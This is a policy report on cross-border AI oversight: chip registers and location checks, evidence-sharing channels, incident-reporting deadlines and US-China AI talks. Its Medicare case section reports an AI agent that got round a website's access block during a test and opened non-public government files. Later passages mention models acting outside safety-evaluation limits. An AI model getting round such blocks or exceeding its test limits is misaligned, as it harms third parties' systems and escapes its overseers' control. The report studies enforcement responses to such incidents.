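Inspecting a selection of chips works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which ones will be chosen and can't put false labels on other equipment. H100s carry a built-in cryptographic key, so an inspector could also confirm each chip's identity by having it sign a random number. The main constraint is a shortage of staff and legal powers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, had only about a dozen export-control officers posted abroad in 2025.

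Inspectors also need a chip register. Trager and colleagues recommend one that records the owner of each advanced chip under a unique number. Chipmakers already assign serial numbers, so the difficult part is keeping the register up to date when owners resell, move or scrap chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure law may not go far enough. According to The Vanguard USA, the trade minister did not say whether data centres would have to give models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could replace smuggled chips with older ones and still report the right total.

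Location verification could show remotely that a chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be no more than about 200 kilometres away along the cable. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

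This method can show that a chip is not in China, but it can't distinguish Johor from Singapore. It fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to respond from another machine. It also can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, although a long silence would be a reason to send an inspector.

By the end of 2025, location verification was close to practical use but not yet generally required. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring it for exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Some buyers may distrust the idea. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and other hidden functions in its chips, but the company denied that they existed.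 A system that reveals only the country and lets outside experts examine its code would be easier to accept.

Power records are the cheapest check, because electricity companies already keep them. But they can't reveal a group of chips just large enough to matter under the American rule on remote access, whose threshold is about 758 H100s. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip. Cooling and other equipment bring this to about 1.4 kilowatts:

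758 × 1.4 kW ≈ 1,060 kW ≈ 1.1 MW

On a site that draws 100 megawatts, this is about 1% of the total. The power used for cooling can change by more than that between a cool night and a hot afternoon. The 2,000 chips in the Johor case would draw 2.8 megawatts, still less than 3% of such a site's power. Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more work per unit of electricity. About 334 of Nvidia's B200s reach the same threshold and would draw about 0.7 megawatts.

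The technology site Tom's Hardware likewise considered it "virtually impossible" to count the chips in a building from its power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA. Total consumption can still expose a large discrepancy. A data centre that claims to run 10,000 H100s at full speed should draw about 14 megawatts, so officials should ask where the chips are if its meter never reads above five megawatts. Separate meters for each hall would help more. In a hall that draws two megawatts, an undeclared tenant with 758 H100s would be difficult to hide because the chips would account for more than half of the power.

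## Share evidence and respond to incidents across borders

Electricity meters and serial numbers can show how much computing a data centre does, but not what a model did there. To prove that a lab broke a safety rule, a regulator needs test results, internal messages and logs, which are usually on the lab's servers in another country. The regulator must persuade the lab to send them or get another government to help.

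### How a regulator gets evidence from abroad

The quickest way to get evidence is to ask the company. A lab that wants to keep selling in a country, or fears bad publicity, may answer within days. But it chooses what to send, and outsiders can't easily tell what it has left out.

Mutual legal assistance is the formal system for getting evidence from another country in criminal cases. Police or prosecutors send a request through their government to a central authority in the other country, which in the United States is the Justice Department. If the request is in order, American prosecutors ask a court to make the company produce the evidence. A 2013 review for President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Many countries also refuse to compel anyone to hand over evidence unless the conduct would be a crime under their own law, a rule called dual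 criminality. Failing to report a safety test is not a crime in most places, and a regulator preparing an administrative fine usually can't use mutual legal assistance.

The US CLOUD Act, which lets American agencies demand data that US companies hold abroad, also allows executive agreements under which foreign police can send orders to American service providers without going through an American court. The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Both cover only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and foreign police may not use them to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. British police can therefore get a British suspect's messages from an American provider, but they can't use the agreement to investigate an American lab.

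Regulators also sign memoranda with each other, as securities regulators have done. These work best when both sides have similar powers, and a foreign AI safety regulator has no US federal counterpart with power over frontier models. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the Federal Trade Commission gather evidence for foreign agencies that pursue fraud and deception. To get that help, the regulator would have to present its case as one of consumer deception, for instance if a lab had lied about its safeguards.

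AI security institutes share test methods and sometimes results. They can work quickly because they rely on agreements with labs instead of court orders, but labs usually give them access in confidence and for research.

| Channel | Who can use it | For what | Usual speed | Can the evidence support a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary answers | Any authority | Anything | Days to weeks | Usually, but the company selects it |
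| Mutual legal assistance | Police and prosecutors | Crimes, often only if both countries punish them | Months, sometimes over a year | Yes, in the criminal case named in the request |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Police and other agencies of the partner country | Crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or more | Days to weeks | Yes, but not against an American company |
| Memorandum between regulators | The regulators that signed it | Breaches within both regulators' powers | Weeks to months | Often, if the memorandum allows it |
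| Arrangement between AI institutes | The institutes | Research and testing | Weeks to months | Generally not |

A less obvious route is Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code, which lets an American court order a company to produce evidence for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted that a European Commission competition case could qualify, so a case under the AI Act might too. But the judge may refuse the request. In *Intel*, the request came from AMD, which had complained to the Commission, and the Commission opposed it.

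Regulators can also get evidence from whistleblowers in other countries. The EU's AI Office has a secure inbox where people who work for model providers can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer in San Francisco could use it without anyone having to go through the US government. The engineer would be taking a risk, because California's protection for AI whistleblowers covers reports to managers and to state and federal authorities, but not reports to the AI Office.

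### The Medicare case

On June 18, 2026 (early June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks online by itself, to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When the site blocked access to some of the data, the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records.

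OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the July attack on Hugging Face led it to review old test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government documents showing that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the intrusion until September 19.

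The site stayed online for about 89 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took about 54 days to notice and another 29 to send a warning, and Services Australia took nearly six more to act. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

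Australian authorities had few ways to compel OpenAI to give them evidence. Australia's computer crime laws can apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence. But he thought the offence would be very difficult to prove, because an AI agent can't legally intend anything and a prosecutor would have to show that the company or people behind the agent had intent or knowledge.

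That offence carries at most two years in prison, below the three-year minimum in Australia's CLOUD Act agreement. Australian police also could not have used the agreement to target OpenAI even for a more serious crime, because it is an American company. They could still have asked for mutual legal assistance, but this requires a criminal case, and they never opened one. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but this overstates what is known, because police did not investigate.

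Parliament also had limited power. Its committees can summon people in Australia but can't force an executive to travel from California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and conceded that the company should have given notice much sooner. Australian parliamentary privilege generally prevents prosecutors from relying on such testimony to prove a case.

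The Australian government asked OpenAI for help and checked what it could. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on September 16 and arranged a call with its security team in San Francisco. Services Australia compared OpenAI's account with its own logs, which were probably the best independent evidence it had. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained directly to Altman. Australia does not appear to have formally asked the US government for evidence.

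On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but did not publish the findings. Albanese promised a new safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog that quotes the recommendations, the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) also notes that the proposals set no reporting rule or start date.

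The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would avoid most of the difficulty over intent, but prosecutors would need evidence of the company's precautions, and most of that evidence would be in San Francisco. If American law had no similar offence, dual criminality could also make the evidence harder to get. Australia would benefit from discussing the wording with the US Justice Department before it passes the law.

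Another proposal would protect companies that report incidents promptly, similar to Australia's "limited use" rules for cyber incidents. Those rules restrict how the government can use information a company volunteers, including as evidence against that company. Some protection is sensible, because companies may hide incidents if every report leads to a fine. But the law should let the regulator demand the same facts separately. Otherwise, a lab could prevent its worst evidence from being used against it by reporting it first.

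Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### When notice would have been due

Australia already has reporting deadlines, but for other kinds of organisations and incidents. For example, businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report ransomware payments within 72 hours since May 2025, according to Protiviti (2026). OpenAI's case was different because the company had paid no ransom and its own agent had carried out the intrusion.

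Three newer sets of rules give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

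The table applies these rules to the Medicare case as if each had covered it. It counts time from August 12, the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident.

| Rule | Deadline | Notice due | Who receives it | Days before OpenAI's actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | August 15 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 26 |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | The EU's AI Office | 24 |
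| SB 53 | 15 days | August 27 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 14 |

A company can dispute when the reporting period begins. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". If the period began only when a lab finished investigating, and OpenAI had finished on September 7, its September 10 email would have met even the 72-hour deadline. A rule should therefore start the period when a company has good reason to suspect an incident, and let it correct the details later.

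None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion; only better monitoring could have done that. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its training models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. A law could require this of every lab that gives an agent internet access.

The rules might not have covered the incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident mainly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases such a risk. The intrusion into a statistics website, which Services Australia first rated low-impact, probably meets none of these criteria. The EU Code applies only to serious incidents, and OpenAI could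 argue that it had never placed this unreleased model on the EU market.

Even with broader definitions, Australia would have had no right to a warning. Each report goes to an authority in Brussels, California or New York, and none of the three laws requires that authority to tell the country whose systems a model attacked. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so Australian officials couldn't use that law to get a copy.

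The EU is in a slightly better position to help. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement. Australia could negotiate one now, before its own regulator exists. The Commission could still withhold a report, so the arrangement should commit each side to warning the other within a day when a model has attacked the other's systems.

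After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to promptly notify any other country that may be affected by a nuclear accident, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement for AI would make the lab's home government responsible for notifying other countries. That government could pass on a company's report within hours, but it would first need a law requiring the company to report to it.

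Until then, Australia can make notification a condition of access to its market. That would apply to OpenAI, which has customers and staff there, but not to a lab that has neither.

### Singapore's request to the United States

Singapore's experience shows that a government can ask for help repeatedly and still get little. Although the case concerns chips and suspected fraud rather than model safety, the police needed the same kind of help a safety regulator would.

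In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore began investigating companies that had bought servers, probably containing Nvidia chips, and shipped them to Malaysia. Police suspected the buyers had lied about where the servers were going. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but lying to a supplier can be fraud under its own law. The suppliers in the United States and whoever received the servers had the records that could settle the question. In March 2025, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders," according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. He had already asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

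One of the companies under investigation was the cloud company Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police wanted information from Supermicro, an American server maker, but found its cooperation limited. They asked US officials for help at a meeting on July 7, 2025, and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. On November 12, 2026, the home affairs ministry said Singapore had "to date received limited information or assistance" about the company (The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*).

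By then the police had lost some of their leverage. They had held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months, but in February 2026 they concluded that they lacked the evidence to show she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company, and she left the country. No one can know whether the American records would have led to a charge or cleared her. The investigation into the company continues.

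The American response has been brief. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department referred to a March press statement about three arrests in a related smuggling case, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The two governments discussed Megaspeed in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking. Supermicro rejects Singapore's account and says that it worked openly with the authorities and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026) in RedState, a partisan outlet.

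US officials may have had a legitimate reason to hold back. Prosecutors often refuse to share evidence while their own case is open, and RedState reports that the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed. Singapore also has no general mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, only a 2000 agreement on drug crimes, so it depended heavily on goodwill. But even with an active case, US officials could have explained that they couldn't share the records yet.

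Information also moved slowly in other directions. Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only when US export-control officers came to check a shipment in June 2025. In April 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the United States had not approached Singapore to share information about Singaporean involvement in the March smuggling case (*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). Malaysia's prime minister said in November that his country had received no formal request from either government (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). Shanmugam had asked Malaysia for information 20 months earlier, but Singapore's police may have made that request to their counterparts informally. A regulator that wants a record of its request, and a clear refusal if there is one, should also use the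 formal channel.

On November 23 the US government moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two countries were working out a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore should ask for commitments from both sides, such as naming a contact and replying to requests within 30 days, even if the reply is no. It has some bargaining power, because the United States needs information from Singapore to trace chips and now considers Singapore's cooperation when deciding on licences.

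### Joint tests by AI institutes

Governments can also create evidence together by testing the same models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, brought together Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

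Its first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in late 2024, tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The teams measured the model's general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the scores, even on fairly simple tests.

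The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led teams from nine members, not including the United States. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from Mandarin and French to Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and intellectual property. Both humans and another AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI model's judgments sometimes differed from the humans'.

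A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led tests on cybersecurity, using a mix of open and closed models. The teams concentrated on how to test agents, because the methods were too new to support firm conclusions about the models. They had to check each step an agent took as well as whether it finished the task, since an agent can fail at a harmful task simply because it is bad at using its tools.

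These exercises are useful preparation, but a regulator couldn't fine a lab on the results. Suppose an agent does something forbidden in 5% of test runs. An institute that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it happen at least once, while an institute that runs it 60 times has a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

One institute could honestly report that the agent passed and another that it failed, and the lab's lawyers would cite the first report. For the results to support a penalty, a law or binding standard would have to set the number of runs, the model's settings and the failure rate that counts as a breach. The testers would also have to record the exact model version, because the lab may have changed the model before the hearing.

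Anyone can test an open-weight model, but institutes usually need a lab's permission to test a closed model before release. If labs expected every result to reach prosecutors, many would give the institutes less access. Confidentiality agreements reassure labs, but may also stop an institute from passing a worrying result to a regulator in another country.

The EU's AI Office is both a member of the network and a regulator, so it could use a joint result as a reason to open its own evaluation and base any fine on that evaluation. The British institute has no such power. Australia's planned regulator might have it, since the government wants the regulator to evaluate models independently and punish companies, but the government has not yet introduced the bill to parliament.

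## Seek cooperation from the United States and China

When Australia wanted evidence from OpenAI and Singapore wanted it from an American server maker, both depended on what the companies and the US government chose to send. Other governments that want to check a frontier lab will usually face the same problem with the United States or China, where most of the leading labs are headquartered. These two countries are also the hardest to pressure, because they can withhold things that everyone else needs.

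### Hosts that can cut off their critics

The US government already controls who may use some American models. It at one point restricted Anthropic's Mythos model to US nationals, according to *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026). An Economist editorial republished by Hindustan Times predicts that both the United States and China will limit access for economic and strategic reasons as well as safety. It quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of the French lab Mistral AI, asking whether a country's factories would still run if it lost American models and data centres.

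Dependence on American models weakens a government's threat to close its market. If the European Commission bars an American model, the lab loses sales, but if Washington withdraws American models from Europe, thousands of European companies may have to stop work that depends on them. The disruption would grow as those companies use AI more. Building a rival would take more money than most governments have. According to the editorial, OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion.

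China has less power to cut off models that its labs have already published with open weights, since anyone with a copy can keep running them. But it could stop its labs from releasing future open-weight models.

### What partners can offer or withhold

China has shown how to pressure the United States effectively. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronic parts. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The threat worked because American factories would have run short quickly and had few other suppliers. China still has this option. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that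 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the American chip rule of November 2026.

No other country has leverage this strong, although some come close. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its best machines to China, so it can't threaten to cut off those sales. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of older machines. Stopping those sales would cost ASML a large share of its revenue and give its Chinese rivals more customers.

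A Dutch threat against the United States would take even longer to work, because chip factories in Taiwan would keep running the machines they have unless ASML also refused to service them. Washington could retaliate by stopping production of ASML's machines, since ASML makes an essential part, the light source, in San Diego. A Dutch government might take that risk in a catastrophe, but it would be very unlikely to do so because a lab had refused to hand over its test results.

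South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and withholding it would hurt within months. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, and the Economist editorial notes that President Trump has been willing to use his allies' military dependence in negotiations.

Sites and electricity work better as an offer. AI companies badly need computing power, and the editorial suggests that a country could provide data centres if a developer promised it the same models that American customers get. The country could ask for access for its safety inspectors in the same contract. It would have to provide the data centres quickly, because a nine-month delay harms a data centre's economics nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill, according to an estimate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cited in the editorial. The average wait for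 a grid connection is three years in Britain and three and a half in Germany, compared with two in the United States, so Britain would have to speed up its grid connections before it could offer much.

Such a contract would bind only the company. If the US government ordered a lab to stop serving foreigners, the lab would obey. The host would still have the data centre, which gives it some bargaining power, but a data centre is of limited use without the models.

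Testing expertise is the easiest thing to offer. The UK's AI Security Institute has experienced evaluators whom the labs already work with, and accepting its help would have no political downside for Washington or Beijing. Withholding that help would give the UK no leverage, since American labs can hire other testers. A partner with good testers can therefore gain a role in the process, but it can't make a host country act on what they find.

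### What the United States enforces at home

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

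No official could fine a company under the accord for dismissing its auditor. The company's promise may still have some legal effect, because US law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. The commission or the investors would have to prove that the company had misled somebody, which is harder than proving that it had skipped an audit.

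The federal government has more influence before a model comes out. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes a strict American review of new models that is "voluntary" only in name. The Economist editorial says the government improvised the rules it used to control access to the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models. This control lets the government stop a dangerous release, but a lab can't know in advance what it must prove, and a foreign regulator can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or to give Americans access first.

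In the United States, the binding safety duties come from state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents within set deadlines. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

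| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who supervises | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules; the attorney general can sue |
| Where the money comes from | The state budget | A department that lives mainly on charges to the companies it regulates |
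| Independent audit | Not required, but labs must describe how they use outside assessors | Not required |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York has the better design because its office can update the rules without waiting for the legislature, and its department has long experience examining rich companies. In California, reports go to an agency that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes.

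The state penalties are small. For a lab with a turnover of $20 billion, California's $1 million penalty is 0.005% of turnover, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be $600 million. New York's legislature voted for penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. A large lab will obey these state laws mainly to protect its reputation and avoid a public lawsuit.

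California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally and to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The EU has difficulty regulating these risks.

Foreign governments could therefore gain a lot from working with the states. If the Commission found that a lab had given it and California conflicting information, it could send the evidence to California's attorney general, who can sue over false statements. The US Constitution limits agreements between states and foreign governments but leaves room for practical cooperation. In 2019 the first Trump administration sued California for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, but a federal court ruled for California in 2020.

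### Federal attempts to override the states

The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI, partly because companies complain about having to follow different rules in each state. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order also asked for a proposal that Congress create a single national standard.

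An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier safety that SB 53 could conflict with. The threat to withhold broadband money is more useful against a poor state than against California.

The November elections made a federal override of state AI laws less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. From January 2027, a bill that only abolished state laws would need Democratic votes in both chambers. Democrats might accept an override in return for strong federal duties, but Trump could veto that bill. For the next two years, the states will most likely keep their laws and the federal government will add little.

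A good American federal law would be better for foreign governments than the present arrangement, because it could create a regulator with the power to sign agreements, inspect labs and answer requests for evidence. A federal law that overrode the few binding rules American labs have, without giving a regulator these powers, would be much worse.

### China's binding rules

China has more binding AI rules than the United States, but most deal with what a chatbot says to the public. The main ones are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote them with six other bodies and leads their enforcement. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC.

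According to a 2024 technical document, the assessment requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as content that threatens state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model has to give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer.

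The document also mentions models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. It treats these as long-term risks for companies to watch and sets no pass mark for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control in more detail, but it is guidance, and companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

Other Chinese rules address severe risks indirectly. Since December 2023, China has required ethics committees to review some kinds of research and outside experts to review the riskiest projects again, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. The science ministry leads this work. The review requirement is one of the few Chinese rules that can apply to a project before release, but reviewers assess research ethics and need not test the finished model. A new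 article in China's Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no specific duties.

China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in American states. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one. The rule would probably cover an AI agent that damaged a Chinese company's own network, but whether it would cover an agent that escaped from a test and attacked somebody abroad is less clear.

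Unlike any American regulator, the CAC can suspend a service without first winning a case in court. But the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company develops without offering them there. The Shanghai developer in the Johor case, which trains in Malaysia and sells in Europe, could therefore stay outside them entirely. A foreign government that wanted China to supervise such a developer would be asking for a new rule, and Beijing would want something in return.

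### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The current round began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of that summit and the September summit. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 20 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi approved the idea at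 the White House a few days later.

The name caused some confusion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but doesn't say what these are. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of an agreement.

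Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That statement is much vaguer and doesn't mention the military.

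| Commitment | Who has described it | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in written statements | Meetings either take place or they don't |
| A direct channel for serious incidents | The White House and Bessent, who says both sides agreed | No procedure announced |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as something he expects | No procedure announced |
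| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | No procedure announced |
| "Minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance | No list of the guardrails |
| More cooperation on AI | China's written account of the November meeting | Too vague to check |

The White House had not published its own account of the Shenzhen meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. An official text could still show that the two sides agreed to more than is now public. Until then, other governments should treat the incident channel as a real plan, but should not assume that the guardrails are more than a remark.

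EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Whether a hotline works depends on these details. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open permanently staffed centres in their capitals, and later treaties listed the messages that had to go through them. The American and Chinese militaries have telephone links, but after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

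A government can also pass on only the incidents it knows about. If the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website had entered a Chinese hospital's system instead, the US government might have learned of it no sooner than Australia learned of the actual break-in, because no general federal law requires labs to report such incidents to it. The United States would need such a law for its side of the channel to work well.

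Both countries have a reason to cooperate. American models have attacked outside companies during tests, and the German Marshall Fund notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked the other's power grid, a quick explanation could stop the victim from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Even without general trust, each side would want to avoid retaliation for an attack it hadn't ordered.

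### The EU's push for a global agreement

The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a global agreement easier to reach. According to Uuk's summary of the Financial Times report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss the subject with the new Congress, and technology chief Henna Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

A Democratic majority in Congress can't make Trump sign a treaty. The president negotiates treaties, and two thirds of the Senate must approve them. With enough votes to override a veto, Congress could pass a domestic law requiring labs to test their models. Such a law might do more for Europeans than an international declaration.

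The EU has not said publicly what the agreement would require or how a host would be punished for breaking it. Its AI Act already binds foreign labs in the European market and would still do so if the global talks failed. This makes the EU a stronger negotiator than Britain or Canada, which have no comparable law, but Washington can respond by threatening tariffs, as it did over the Digital Markets Act.

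France has tried a different route with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments, ten companies and several civil society groups signed on November 9. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for test methods and results that aren't sensitive. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but no Chinese labs. Neither the United States nor the Chinese government signed.

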